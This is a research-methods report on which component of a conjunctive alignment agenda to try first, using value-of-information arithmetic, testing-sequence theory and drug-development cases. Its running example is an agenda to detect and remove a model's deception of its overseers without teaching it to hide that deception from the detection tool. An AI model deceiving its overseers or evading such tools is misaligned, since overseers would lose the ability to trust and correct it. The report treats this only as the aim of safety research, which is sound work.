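# Working first on the part of an alignment agenda most likely to be impossible

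## What does it mean for an alignment agenda to rest on a part that may be impossible?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems, especially very capable ones, do what the people who build and use them intend. Training alone does not ensure this. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different setting.

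An alignment *agenda* is a research plan that names an alignment goal and the *components* needed to reach it. A component may be a definition, an algorithm or an empirical assumption. A *conjunctive agenda* reaches its goal only if every component succeeds. Suppose a group wants a guarantee that a certain model never deceives its overseers. The group needs a definition of deception precise enough to check, a tool that finds deception in the model's internal workings, and a training method that removes what the tool finds without teaching the model to hide deception from the tool. The definition and the tool would be useful without the training method, but they would not provide the guarantee.

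An alignment agenda rests on a part that may be impossible when one necessary component is so unlikely to work that it keeps the whole agenda's chance of success low, however well the other components go. If an agenda needs three independent components and each has an 80% chance of success, the agenda has a 51% chance. If one component's chance is 10% instead, the agenda's chance falls to about 6%, and making the other two certain would raise it only to 10%.

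### Mayer's A, B and C

In *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, Johannes Mayer, who writes about alignment on the forum LessWrong, reduces the problem to a simple case. An agenda will solve alignment only if researchers solve all three of its parts, A, B and C. C looks very hard, and they are not sure they can solve it at all. They work on A instead because it looks manageable, and sometimes also because it is more fun. If C turns out to have no solution, all their work on A is wasted. Mayer worries most about the case where A gives quick feedback, because the researchers then feel that they are making progress the whole time.

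He allows work on A when it helps with C or shows how tractable C is, but he warns against choosing A to avoid C. The two can look identical from the outside, since the researcher is working on A in both cases.

A reader of the post objected with the example of a start-up that runs an online market for childcare. The company wants marketing that keeps parents and providers in balance, checks on every provider's licence and background, and a booking calendar that is always correct and always reachable. Strictly speaking, nobody can build that calendar, because the CAP theorem shows that a distributed database can't stay both consistent and available when its network splits. Yet it would be silly for the founders to start with the calendar, or to close the company over it, because network splits are rare and a calendar that is occasionally out of date is good enough.

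In reply, Mayer narrowed his claim to cases where success requires solving all the parts. The company is not such a case, because it can make some money with none of the three problems solved and a bit more with each partial solution. Mayer added that the list should include only parts the researchers could not drop. The reader had offered an alignment version in which C was the principal-agent problem, the general difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to serve your interests. Mayer answered that this C was more or less the whole of alignment, so dividing the problem up had achieved nothing.

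Their underlying disagreement was about whether alignment is conjunctive. Mayer holds that a 90% solution is worth roughly nothing, since a powerful system built on it would still kill its makers. His critic considered that an open question and expected progress on A and B to keep some value even if nobody ever solves C. Anyone who agrees with the critic has much less reason to care about the order of work. The answer can also differ across the field. A guarantee against deception is conjunctive almost by definition, while a plan to make deception rarer probably is not.

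### Three things people mean by "hard"

The advice to "start with the hardest part" is ambiguous. "Hard" can mean likely to be infeasible, slow to complete, or poorly understood, and each kind of difficulty calls for a different response.

A component is *infeasible* if no amount of work would complete it. The perfect booking calendar is an example.

A slow component takes a lot of labour, but its outcome is in little doubt. A team might take a year to collect and check a hundred thousand human judgements about whether a model's answers mislead people, but it would almost certainly succeed. A team that takes "hardest" to mean "slowest" and begins with this work has picked about the worst place to start, because it will do a lot of work and learn almost nothing about whether the agenda can succeed.

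A component is poorly understood when nobody can yet say what would count as solving it. The definition of deception in the example above is probably like this. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that this kind of difficulty now holds the field back more than any other. He says AI is rapidly automating technical execution, but turning a fuzzy concern into a precise question still takes human judgement about whether the question captures the right concern. He expects this to remain true for at least 18 months, though that forecast could easily be wrong. If he is even roughly right, the choice of where to start will depend less and less on how long a component's technical work takes and more on how poorly the component is understood.

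Vagueness also makes it harder to find out whether a component is infeasible. *How To Choose A Subproblem*, an essay by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, treats "too vague" and "too hard" as separate faults in a problem, and notes that people working on a vague problem have trouble telling whether they are making progress. It is just as hard for them to tell that they have failed. So a poorly understood component usually has to be stated clearly before anyone can ask whether it is possible. For example, David Hilbert asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given statement of formal logic is provable. The question stayed open for years, partly because nobody had defined exactly what a mechanical procedure was. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each supplied a definition and used it to prove that no such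 procedure exists.

Haziness is therefore weak evidence of impossibility. Some hazy problems turn out to be easy once somebody states them properly.

### The monkey and the pedestal

The best-known version of the advice comes from outside AI. Astro Teller runs X, the lab for long-shot technology projects owned by Google's parent company. In *Tackle the Monkey First*, Teller (2016) asks readers to imagine teaching a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal, and to decide how to divide their time and money between training the monkey and building the pedestal. His answer is to spend no time on the pedestal. He expects some people to build it first anyway, because their boss will eventually ask for an update, and a good-looking pedestal makes a better impression than a list of reasons why monkeys are hard to teach.

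Teller's real example is Foghorn, a project at X to turn seawater into carbon-neutral liquid fuel. The main doubt was about the fuel's price, since Teller calls building the core technology relatively straightforward. X would stop investing unless the team could show that the fuel could become cost-competitive within five years. After working on that question, the team closed its own project, which freed X's resources for others more likely to succeed. This is a company describing its own culture at its best, and it offers no comparison with a team that started with the easier part. The case is still useful because the part most likely to make the project fail was the fuel's cost, while an engineer asked to identify "the hard part" might well have pointed to the machinery.

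Annie Duke, who writes about decision-making, sees a second problem with building pedestals first. She argues that every dollar or minute spent on the easy work makes it harder to walk away later, because people hate to abandon what they have already put money or time into. On this view, a team that leaves the monkey until last wastes its work on the pedestal and also becomes less able to accept bad news about the monkey when it comes.

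John Wentworth is an alignment researcher whom people often ask to judge their project ideas. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, he calls looking for clever ways around the hard things "far and away the most common failure mode" among people who say they work on alignment. This is his impression, and he has strong views about what the hard things are.

A review in epidemiology comes closer to measuring how a whole literature drifted towards what was easy to do. *Rounding up the usual suspects* (Braithwaite, Ban and colleagues, 2021) covers 221 studies of the link between education and life expectancy. Such a study can mislead if a third factor, such as family money, produces both the schooling and the long life. Only 5% of the studies measured social support, 0.5% measured conscientiousness, and none measured inherited capital. Far more measured health (49%) or income (21%), but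 these are mostly consequences of education, so measuring them does little to show whether education lengthens life. Braithwaite and colleagues' explanation is that investigators form their questions around the data they already have. The parallel with alignment is loose, because none of these investigators was avoiding an impossible task.

### What an early failure is worth

Everyone in the monkey story agrees that the monkey might be untrainable. The case for finding out early depends on how much that knowledge is worth. Decision theory's standard measure of this is the *value of information*, which is how much better one expects to do by learning something before a decision than by deciding without it. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) sets out the method for people who fund medical research, who can use it, among other things,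 to decide when to stop developing a treatment.

Suppose a team's agenda is worth 10 if component C is feasible and nothing otherwise. The team thinks C has a 40% chance of being feasible, and it has another project that is certain to be worth 3. It can also run a *probe*, a low-effort test that shows whether a component is feasible without completing it. Assume for now that the probe is always right.

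- Deciding without the probe, the team picks the agenda: 0.4 × 10 = **4**.
- Deciding after the probe, it switches if C is infeasible: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 = **5.8**.

The value of the information is the difference, 1.8, and the team should run the probe if it costs less than that. Real probes can give wrong results, so Fenwick and colleagues distinguish perfect information from the information a study of limited size would give. If the probe detected an infeasible C only half the time and never flagged a feasible one as infeasible, its value would halve to 0.9.

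If the team has no other project to turn to after a bad result, the second line becomes 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, and the probe is worth nothing. The same is true if the other project exists but the team would carry on with the agenda regardless, out of loyalty or because a funder insists. Daphne Koller states the general rule in a Stanford lecture slide, *Value-of-Information*, that information has no value if it will not change your decision. A *decisive test* is one where a bad result would make the researchers change or drop the agenda.

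Learning early that part of an agenda is infeasible is useful only if the researchers would then do something else. Say that A and B take five months each, and that two months of work on C would reveal that it is infeasible. Starting with C would save the team the ten months it would otherwise have spent on A and B before finding out. The team could then pursue another agenda or a weaker version of the same goal, or just not spend the money. Foghorn's team could stop with a clear conscience partly because X had other projects waiting for the resources, and Mayer also says that one should switch if C proves impossible. The early bad news would be of little use to a researcher who believes that every rival agenda is hopeless.

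The same calculation shows that the components worth testing early are the ones in real doubt. If the team were 95% sure that C was feasible, the perfect probe would be worth only 0.15, because it would almost never change the team's decision. If the team were 95% sure that C was infeasible, it would already be working on the other project, and the probe would be worth 0.35, for the small chance that it would bring the team back. Braithwaite and colleagues make the same point about medical hypotheses, which are often most worth studying when they have a moderate chance of being true. If everyone already knows that a component is hopeless, that is a reason to drop the agenda today.

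### Two policies

*Riskiest-first* means starting with the component most likely to prove infeasible. The strongest reason to do this is that all the other components would lose their value if this one failed, so the researchers should find out whether it can work while they have put in little effort and can still turn to something else.

*Easiest-first* means starting with the components most likely to succeed. The strongest reason for it is that easier work gives researchers the skills, tools and facts they need to solve the hard component, or to treat a failure to solve it as evidence that it is impossible.

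Teller's story makes riskiest-first look obviously right because that second reason doesn't apply in it. Building the pedestal teaches nobody anything about training the monkey, and it carries no risk of its own, so there is nothing to learn by doing it early. The parts of a research agenda are seldom like this. One commenter on Mayer's post argued that solving easier versions of the hard parts builds the tools and intuition needed for them.

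Neither policy, as stated, accounts for the time or money needed to find out whether a component fails. Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, proposed ranking tasks by how informative they are per unit of time. For a conjunctive agenda, this roughly means ranking components by *failure probability per unit cost*, the chance that a component fails divided by the time or money needed to find out. On that measure, a component with a 30% chance of failing that a team could settle in a week ranks well above one with a 60% chance that would take two years.

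## If every part must work, which should be tried first?

A team should start with the component that has the highest probability of failure per unit of effort, and continue in descending order. This order minimizes the expected effort if the components succeed or fail independently, the team can try them in any order, it learns whether each one works only by finishing it, and it stops at the first failure.

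The order in which a team tries the components affects how much work it does before finding out whether the agenda succeeds, but not the chance of success. Cook (2012) retells a guessing game from a talk by Don Reinertsen, who writes about product development. A player pays $2 to guess a random two-digit number and wins $200 if the guess is right. The chance of winning is 1%, so the game is fair. In a second version, the player pays $1 to guess the first digit, hears whether it was right, and only then decides whether to pay another $1 to guess the second. The chance of winning is still 1%, but nine times out of ten the player stops after the first dollar. The average cost falls from $2 to $1.10, while the average prize is still $2. A conjunctive agenda lets a team save work in the same way, because after one failure it can skip the remaining components.

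### Two components, and then many

Let components 1 and 2 cost c₁ and c₂ months of work, and let p₁ and p₂ be their chances of success. A team that starts with component 1 always pays c₁, and pays c₂ only if component 1 works, so its expected cost is c₁ + p₁c₂. In the other order the expected cost is c₂ + p₂c₁. Component 1 should go first when

c₁ + p₁c₂ < c₂ + p₂c₁

Collecting the c₁ terms on the left and the c₂ terms on the right gives (1 − p₂)c₁ < (1 − p₁)c₂. Dividing both sides by c₁c₂ gives

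(1 − p₁)/c₁ > (1 − p₂)/c₂

Each side is now one component's chance of failure divided by its cost.

The same comparison works for longer lists. Swapping two neighbours doesn't change what the team spends before it reaches the pair. Nor does it change what the team spends afterwards, because the team gets past the pair only if both components work, whichever came first. So the swap saves money exactly when the second of the two has the higher ratio. Any list that isn't sorted from the highest ratio to the lowest has at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order. A team can keep swapping such pairs until the list is sorted, and since none of these swaps raises the cost, no other order costs less than the sorted one.

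Operations researchers had stated this problem by 1959, calling it the least-cost testing sequence. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, by Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, describes the factory version, in which a finished item has to pass several inspections, each with its own cost, and the inspector stops at the first failure. Ünlüyurt's *Sequential testing problem* (2025) reviews a wider family of problems, in which someone tests the parts of a system until they know whether the whole system works. For a system that needs every part, Ünlüyurt credits the sorting rule to a 1972 paper by R. Butterworth.

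Kumar and colleagues also consider a factory that can rework an item after it fails. Researchers can often do the same by patching a broken definition or weakening an assumption. The sorting rule still works if the team includes expected repair time in the time a component takes, and counts only the failures it can't repair.

### An agenda with three components

The following agenda and its numbers are invented. A team needs to define deception, develop a method for searching a model's internal workings for it, and apply that method to a real model.

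| Component | Months of work | Chance of success | Failure probability per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 6 | 90% | 1.7% |
| Search method | 18 | 25% | 4.2% |
| Application | 9 | 70% | 3.3% |

Riskiest-first means trying the search method, then the application, then the definition. The expected time is 18 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.25 × 0.7 × 6 = 21.3 months. Easiest-first reverses this order, and its expected time is 6 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 18 = 25.4 months, the longest of the six possible orders. In every order, the chance of success is 15.75%, and a team that succeeds spends 33 months.

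The saving is about 16%, which is worthwhile but much less than the advice to start with the hardest part might suggest. Steinhardt estimates that sorting tasks this way should make a researcher two to three times as efficient, though he offers no data. A gain that large requires a component that is very likely to fail and takes very little effort to try.

The best order can also reverse. If the search method takes 60 months instead of 18, it is still the component most likely to fail, but its failure probability per month drops to 1.25%, the lowest of the three, so it should be tried last. Doing the application first, then the definition and then the search method takes 51.0 months on average, compared with 63.3 when starting with the search method. In this case, trying the riskiest component first is bad advice, because the team would spend five years on the search method to avoid the risk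 of wasting 15 months on the other two.

The search method should no longer go first well before that, once it takes more than 22.5 months. Few research teams can tell an 18-month problem from a 23-month one in advance, but the mistake hardly matters so close to the threshold. Swapping two neighbouring components changes the expected time in proportion to the difference between their ratios, so when the ratios are close, either can go first. At 23 months, starting with the search method adds only 0.15 months compared with starting with the application.

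### Prerequisites and parallel work

Often some components can't be started until others are finished. A team may be unable to begin a search method for deception before somebody has defined deception. With that restriction, the best order in the example is definition, search method, application, at 24.2 months. The definition is the safest component, but it moves from last place to first because the search method depends on it.

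We can see this by treating the definition and the search method as one test. The pair takes 6 + 0.9 × 18 = 22.2 months on average and fails 77.5% of the time, or 3.5% per month. That is just above the application's 3.3%, so the pair goes first. Ünlüyurt cites a fast procedure from 1973 that combines tests in roughly this way and handles any case where each test has at most one direct prerequisite. With more complicated prerequisites, the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of tests grows. The same is true when the tests' results depend on one another, for instance when a failed definition makes a failed search method more likely.

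These results are of limited use for alignment, because the components of a five-part agenda can be tried in only 120 orders, and a spreadsheet can compare them all. Getting the numbers to put in the spreadsheet is harder. Ünlüyurt remarks that even in this literature, papers that apply the methods to real data are quite rare.

The calculations so far also assume one team doing one thing at a time. Three teams could work on the three components at once and all stop as soon as any component failed. If no component had to wait for another, they would use 29.1 team-months on average instead of 21.3, but if the agenda worked they would finish in 18 months rather than 33. A group that thinks it has only two years would have good reason to use the extra team-months.

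### Steinhardt's two methods

Steinhardt came to the question from his own research in machine learning and mathematics. He used to do the parts of a project from easiest to hardest, and often had to throw most of his work away when he reached the hardest part.

He gives two ways to measure how informative a task is per unit of time, and they produce different answers for one of his examples. In that example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard task takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance.

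Steinhardt's first method counts the time that an early failure would save. If he does the easy task first, it has a 10% chance of failing and saving him the 240 minutes of the hard task, an average saving of 24 minutes. If he does the hard task first, it has a 60% chance of failing and saving him 30 minutes, an average of 18, so the easy task should go first. The order would flip if the hard task took only two hours, or if the easy one had a 95% chance of success. This method is equivalent to the sorting rule, which compares each task's chance of failure divided by its time. The argument about swapping neighbours shows that sorting also works for more than two tasks, though Steinhardt thought his method became unworkable there because he saw no way to avoid comparing every possible order, and ten tasks have over 3.6 million.

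The second method assumes that a task can fail at any moment, with the same chance in every minute. If a task takes T minutes and succeeds with probability p, its failure rate is ln(1/p)/T, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is ln(1/0.9)/30, or about 0.0035 per minute, for the easy task and ln(1/0.4)/240, or about 0.0038, for the hard task. The hard task has the higher rate, so it should now go first.

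The methods disagree because they make different assumptions about when a failure becomes apparent. If it becomes apparent only at the end, the hard task always takes 240 minutes. If it can become apparent at any time, the hard task takes about 157 minutes on average, since it fails more often than not and many of those failures come early. The easy task seldom fails, so its average time only falls from 30 minutes to 28.5. Dividing each task's chance of failure by its new average time gives 0.0038 for the hard task and 0.0035 for the easy one, the same rates as in the second method. Both methods therefore follow one rule, which divides a task's chance of failure by the time a researcher can expect to spend before knowing the answer.

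The order makes little difference in this example. Taking the hard task first loses 6 minutes out of about 250 under the first assumption and saves less than 2 out of about 170 under the second. Steinhardt considers both assumptions somewhat wrong in practice. He also sorts chances of success into rough buckets, and his time estimates are off by about 30% on average even with regular practice. Errors of that size may not change the order when the ratios differ widely. In one of his examples, a careful calculation takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, while an unfamiliar task takes 2 hours and has a 65% chance. The unfamiliar task's failure rate per hour is more than twenty times higher, so it should go first under either method.

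### De-risk, then execute

Both methods assume that a researcher learns about a task only by doing it. Steinhardt expects to gain much more by dropping that assumption. He calls probing a task "de-risking". His basic pattern is to de-risk all the components as far as possible and then execute.

His example is a project that needs a large dataset and a model trained on it, either of which could fail. The dataset is probably the slower part, since someone has to find the disk space, convert the files and add material from other sources, but it seems to have to come first. He suggests downloading a few thousand examples, reading some by hand and computing a few summary statistics. This removes much of the doubt about whether the data will suit the project, and takes a small fraction of the effort of setting up the full dataset.

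In the invented agenda, suppose that a two-month probe would expose an infeasible search method half the time and would never reject a feasible one. The probe has a 37.5% chance of stopping the project, or almost 19% per month of work, far more than any component in the table. If the team runs it first, the expected work falls from 21.3 months to 2 + 0.625 × 18 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.175 × 6 = 16.6 months. This saves more than the whole difference between the best and the worst order. A two-month probe would save as much time as it takes even if it caught only about 15% of infeasible search methods.

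When the search method passes the probe, its chance of success rises from 25% to 40%. Its failure probability per month is then 3.3%, the same as the application's, so the team no longer has a reason to work on the search method first. If the probe result were slightly better, the application should come next. A team that decided at the start which part was "the hard part" may keep working on it out of habit, even after a good result means the main risk is in another part.

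The probe is even more valuable if the search method takes 60 months. Without a probe, the best order takes an expected 51.0 months. Starting with the same two-month probe, then doing the application, the definition and finally the search method, reduces that to 33.9 months. The team should therefore test the search method first but finish it last. Much of the disagreement over whether to start with the riskiest or the easiest component goes away once "start with" can mean either testing a component or completing it.

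In theoretical work, Steinhardt recommends looking for counterexamples, both to the result itself and to the technique for proving it. If a method of proof would work equally well under other assumptions that make the result false, it can't prove the original result. For a system with several interacting components, he suggests building a prototype with a "cheating" version of one component, such as one that looks at the test answers, to see how well the rest could possibly perform. He warns against cheating on the component with most of the uncertainty, because the prototype would then leave the main question open.

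He also wants strong evidence before ruling out an approach. One failed experiment may rule out only a thousandth of the ways to carry out the idea, so he asks why it failed and whether everything similar would fail for the same reason. This matters because the possibilities can multiply. If a project has three steps and ten ways to try each, a researcher has 30 things to try if the steps can be solved separately, but could have 1,000 if they interact.

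Steinhardt offers his own record as evidence for this. He made little progress for over a year before working this way, then completed a project every four months on average. He says other changes also helped. One researcher's record can't show how much of the improvement came from de-risking, although the arithmetic gives some reason to think it helped.

### Quick win, fast fail

Drug companies have come closest to measuring the value of testing the riskiest part early. A new drug succeeds only if it is safe, works in people, and can be manufactured. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) argues for a "quick win, fast fail" approach, in which companies look for failure in small early trials before paying for large late ones.

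Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder (2016), in *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*, cite Paul and colleagues' success rates for each stage of drug development. A project has a 51% chance of getting through discovery, 69% through preclinical work, 12.8% through clinical trials and 91% through regulatory review, or 4.1% overall. Clinical trials have the lowest success rate and also account for 63% of the $873 million that companies spend per approved drug, counting the failures.

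The risk is uneven within clinical development, however. According to industry data that Schuhmacher and colleagues also report, 26% of candidates that reach their first patient go on to a pivotal trial, the kind that regulators judge, while 72% of those that reach a pivotal trial go on to submission. Companies can therefore find many of the failures in fairly small studies that aim for *proof of concept*, meaning evidence in people that the drug is likely to work and has no obvious serious side effects.

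Harvard Business Review's *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (2008) gives round numbers for splitting the work at that point. About 20% of candidates pass the early stage, about 70% of those reach the market, and the late stage costs roughly ten times as much per candidate. If the early stage costs 1 unit, the average candidate costs 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 units. Running the late stage first would cost 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 10.7 units, more than three times as much, because the riskier stage is also much cheaper. According to the article, a separate early stage may do little except lengthen the project in fields with better odds at the outset, such as mobile phones and software.

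### Lilly's Chorus unit

No company could run the late stage first, but many do part of its work early. *Lilly's Chorus Experiment* (Longman, 2007) describes how development teams at the drug company Eli Lilly worked out a drug's formulation and manufacturing during its first trials, so that they could move fast if it succeeded. Neil Bodick, a Lilly scientist, designed a small unit called Chorus to do the opposite. Chorus assumed that any compound it received had about a 10% chance of reaching the market. It did only the work needed for proof of concept and postponed two-year cancer studies and most work on manufacturing.

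Chorus began with four compounds that Lilly had shelved. Three failed. The fourth was a painkiller that Lilly had dropped because a related molecule was toxic. Instead of developing a slow-release pill, the unit gave 35 healthy volunteers a liquid version every half hour for six hours, and found that the drug worked as well as an existing one and clearly better than a placebo. Chorus reached this result in 29 months for $3.2 million, while Lilly's average time to proof of concept was 40 months.

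Longman calls this comparison misleading because Lilly's ordinary teams do more in their 40 months. Chorus's general manager, Michael Clayman, expected Lilly to need another 6 to 12 months to prepare each successful compound for the trials that regulators require. That would bring the painkiller's total to 35 to 41 months, so Chorus may save almost no time on a drug that works. The gain comes from the drugs that don't work, because nobody has to do the postponed work on them. The same is true of the invented agenda, where a success takes 33 months whatever the order of the parts.

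Harvard Business Review reported that by the end of 2007 Chorus had finished with seven compounds and had recommended four for full development. According to the article, Chorus worked almost twice as fast as Lilly's standard process, at less than a third of the cost. The article also describes an antipsychotic that Lilly began developing in 2001. Three years later, brain scans showed that little of the drug was reaching the brain. The scans were not a decisive test, because the team argued that tiny amounts might be enough and carried on. In 2006 Lilly passed the drug to Chorus, which showed within seven months that it had no benefit.

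Owens, Raddad and colleagues (2015) reviewed ten years of Chorus in *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* and found it substantially faster and cheaper than traditional development. Schuhmacher and colleagues cite a reported three- to tenfold gain in productivity.

Most of these favourable figures come from people with a stake in them. Owens and colleagues worked for Lilly. Bodick wrote the *Harvard Business Review* article with Robert Armstrong, the Lilly vice-president responsible for Chorus, and a third author. Steven Paul, first author on the "quick win, fast fail" paper, headed Lilly's research laboratories in 2007. Citeline's *Flexion* reports that the founders of Chorus later left to start a company on the same model. These ties don't make the figures wrong, but Lilly never assigned compounds at random to Chorus and to its ordinary teams, so nobody can tell how much of the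 difference came from the method and how much from the choice of compounds.

Figures from outside the unit are inconclusive. Schuhmacher and colleagues calculate that Lilly as a whole spent about $40 billion on research and development from 2006 to 2014 and won approval for four new drugs. At over $10 billion each, that was the second-worst result among 13 companies. This is weak evidence against Chorus, because Chorus had about a tenth of Lilly's early-stage budget in 2008 and a drug takes some 14 years to develop. Comparing one company before and after a change would also be hard to interpret, because success rates shift across the industry. According to *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, the industry-wide success rate of drug programmes fell from 11.2% in 2005 to 5.2% in 2013 and then recovered.

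Other companies' choices are mixed evidence. Roche tried a similar model in the late 1990s and abandoned it, and Longman reports that Wyeth studied Chorus and decided against copying it. A decade later, *Open innovation and external sources of innovation* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and colleagues, 2018) reported that most drug companies had adopted some form of "fail early" policy. That managers widely found the idea persuasive is some evidence for it, though companies also copy one another's mistakes.

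I would put more weight on the limits that Lilly's own people described.

Steven Paul told Longman that the approach would not work for a novel compound unless some early measurement predicted fairly well whether the drug would help patients. The example was heart failure, where many drugs improve the early measurements but fail to keep patients alive. A low-effort test of an alignment component has the same limit, and will save little work if infeasible components usually pass it.

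Chorus also started with better information than an alignment team has. Clayman admitted that he set the unit's probabilities by judgement, but he had spent over ten years at Lilly watching projects with assigned odds succeed or fail. Few alignment agendas have reached a clear outcome, so a researcher who gives a search method a 25% chance has very little to check that number against.

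## How long without success before a part should be judged impossible?

A team will go without a solution at first whether or not the component it is working on is feasible. How strongly a long wait counts against the component depends on how long a solution should take if the component is feasible. A year without success is close to conclusive if a solution should take three months, but weak evidence if it should take five years.

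### How failure changes the odds

The standard model of gradual learning needs only two numbers. A component is feasible with probability p. If it is feasible, a team working on it succeeds at rate λ, which means that the chance of success is the same in every month and the average time to a solution is 1/λ. If it is infeasible, the team never succeeds. A feasible component stays unsolved for t months with probability e^(−λt), so by Bayes' rule the chance that an unsolved component is feasible is

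p·e^(−λt) / (1 − p + p·e^(−λt))

The numerator is the chance that the component is feasible and the team has been unlucky so far. The denominator adds the chance that the component is infeasible. Each time the team works for the mean solving time without success, the odds of feasibility fall to about 0.37 times their previous value.

Here is what happens to a component that starts with a 40% chance of being feasible.

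| Months without success | Mean solving time 12 months | Mean solving time 3 months | Mean of 12 or 60 months, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 6 | 29% | 8% | 34% |
| 12 | 20% | 1% | 28% |
| 24 | 8% | under 0.1% | 21% |
| 48 | 1% | under 0.1% | 13% |

The last column is the most realistic, because a team that doesn't know whether a problem has a solution rarely knows how long the solution would take. After four years of failure, this team still gives the component a 13% chance of being feasible. The slow version accounts for 96% of that chance, because four years of failure mostly rule out a quick solution but are much weaker evidence against a slow one.

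In this model, only time spent on the component itself counts, not years spent on neighbouring problems. The model also simplifies by assuming a constant chance of success per month. If the team's tools improve, that chance rises, and the early failures should count for less than the formula implies.

### Giving up on a part that may be feasible

A team can be right to drop a component without believing it impossible. Suppose the team initially gives the component a 40% chance of being feasible, and solving it is worth as much as 60 months of the team's next-best work. Another month on it is worthwhile only if the chance of succeeding that month, multiplied by 60, is more than 1. If a feasible component takes 12 months to solve on average, the team should stop when the chance of feasibility has fallen to 20%, which takes about a year. If the average is 3 months, the team should stop at 5%,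 after seven and a half months. If the average is more than 24 months, the team should never start, despite the 40% chance that the component is feasible.

In a paper for *Operations Research*, Kevin McCardle, Ilia Tsetlin and Robert Winkler studied when to abandon a research project and search for a new one. They report in their summary for INSEAD Knowledge, *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*, that the best time to stop depends on how fast new projects turn up and how fast the researcher usually finishes one. It hardly depends on the project's chance of success, so long as that chance is below about 50%.

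This sounds wrong at first, but a stripped-down version of the problem shows why it holds. A team spends s months on average finding a project, works on it for at most T months, and then looks for another if it hasn't succeeded. Every project has the same p and λ. The expected time to the first success is

1/λ + (s + (1 − p)T) / (p(1 − e^(−λT)))

and the T that makes this smallest satisfies

e^(λT) − 1 − λT = λs / (1 − p)

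The chance of success, p, affects the time limit only through 1 − p, which changes little when p is small. With a mean solving time of 12 months and 3 months to find a new project, the team should give up after 7.8 months if p is 5% and after 9.5 months if p is 40%. A low p gives the team little reason to switch sooner because the replacement is just as unlikely to succeed. The search time makes a bigger difference. At p = 40%, the limit is 5.8 months if a new project takes one month to find and 16.8 months if it takes a year.

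So there is no fixed level of doubt at which to quit. The team that started with a 5% chance of its project being feasible quits when that chance falls to 2.7%, while the team that started at 40% quits at 23%.

For alignment, s is the hard number to estimate. The rule assumes that a researcher who drops one agenda can find another about as good, but researchers disagree about whether any exist. Someone who expects to spend years looking for a replacement should persist much longer than someone who already has five plausible ideas.

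*Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) fitted a model of this kind to proposals before the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. It estimated that 60% of the proposals were good enough to publish, but that only a third of those good ones survived the review process. If no bad proposal gets through, 20 out of 100 proposals succeed, and 40 of the 80 that don't are good. A proposal known only to have been unsuccessful therefore had about a one in two chance of being good. A standards proposal is much smaller than an alignment component, and the people working on it have to satisfy reviewers as well as solve the problem. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat every abandoned project as a failed one.

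### Going back to an abandoned approach

So far this report has treated the component as a single problem that is either solved or not. In practice a team tries several approaches in turn, and the failure of one could mean that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard.

Wu (2026) models this ambiguity in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*. A researcher can spend resources to think up a new approach, which is either valid or flawed. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds, while work on a valid one succeeds at a rate that depends on whether the problem is easy or hard. The difficulty is the same for every approach.

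If the researcher knows how hard the problem is, the best policy is to work on each approach for the same amount of time, then move to the next without returning to it. When the difficulty is unknown, the best policy includes returning to dropped approaches. In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid and the problem has a 50% chance of being hard. The researcher works on the first approach for 1.06 units of time and the second for another 1.06, then divides effort between the two for another 0.13 before thinking up a third.

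Failure on the second approach weakens the evidence against the first, because it suggests that the problem is hard, and on a hard problem a valid approach would often still look like a failure at this stage. When the researcher leaves the first approach, Wu's formula gives it a 41% chance of being valid and puts the chance that the problem is hard at 60%. After the second approach has failed for just as long, those figures rise to 43% and 69%. A new approach also becomes less attractive, since it too would probably be slow, so the researcher returns to the old ones. Each round of this takes longer than the last.

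Funding can distort the policy. Wu shows that an entrepreneur who bears the whole cost of thinking up new approaches, but receives only part of the reward for success, stays too long with each approach and tries too few. A researcher on a grant may well be in the same position.

In Wu's model, the researcher never stops thinking up new approaches if hard problems are merely slow to solve, but stops after a maximum number if hard problems are impossible.

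By the same reasoning, long work on one approach can't establish that a component is infeasible. Suppose a component has a 40% chance of being feasible and, if it is feasible, any given approach has a 25% chance of being valid. A team that works on one approach forever without success can lower the chance of feasibility only to 33%, because the approach may have been flawed. Five approaches, each pursued until the team is sure it fails, lower the chance to 14%, and ten lower it to below 4%. Steinhardt's advice to rule out a whole approach rather than one version of it rests on this arithmetic.

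It also assumes that the approaches succeed or fail independently. If ten approaches share a mistaken assumption, they will all fail, and the team will learn little more than it would from one failure.

Sometimes the failure of one approach should make the others look more promising. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) studies a set of research projects in which only one can have the potential for a breakthrough. Suppose a component has five possible approaches, and that if it is feasible, exactly one of them works. If the component has a 40% chance of being feasible and the approaches are equally likely to work, each starts with an 8% chance. Once four have failed, the team should lower its estimate that the component is feasible from 40% to 12%, but raise its estimate that the last approach will work from 8% to 12%.

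### Counterexamples and the shutdown button

Failed attempts are the weakest evidence that a part is impossible, because they can also result from bad luck, poor execution or a problem that takes a long time to solve. A counterexample proves that one construction fails, so further work on that construction will not help. A theorem can rule out a whole class of constructions, and its assumptions show what researchers would have to give up to avoid its conclusion.

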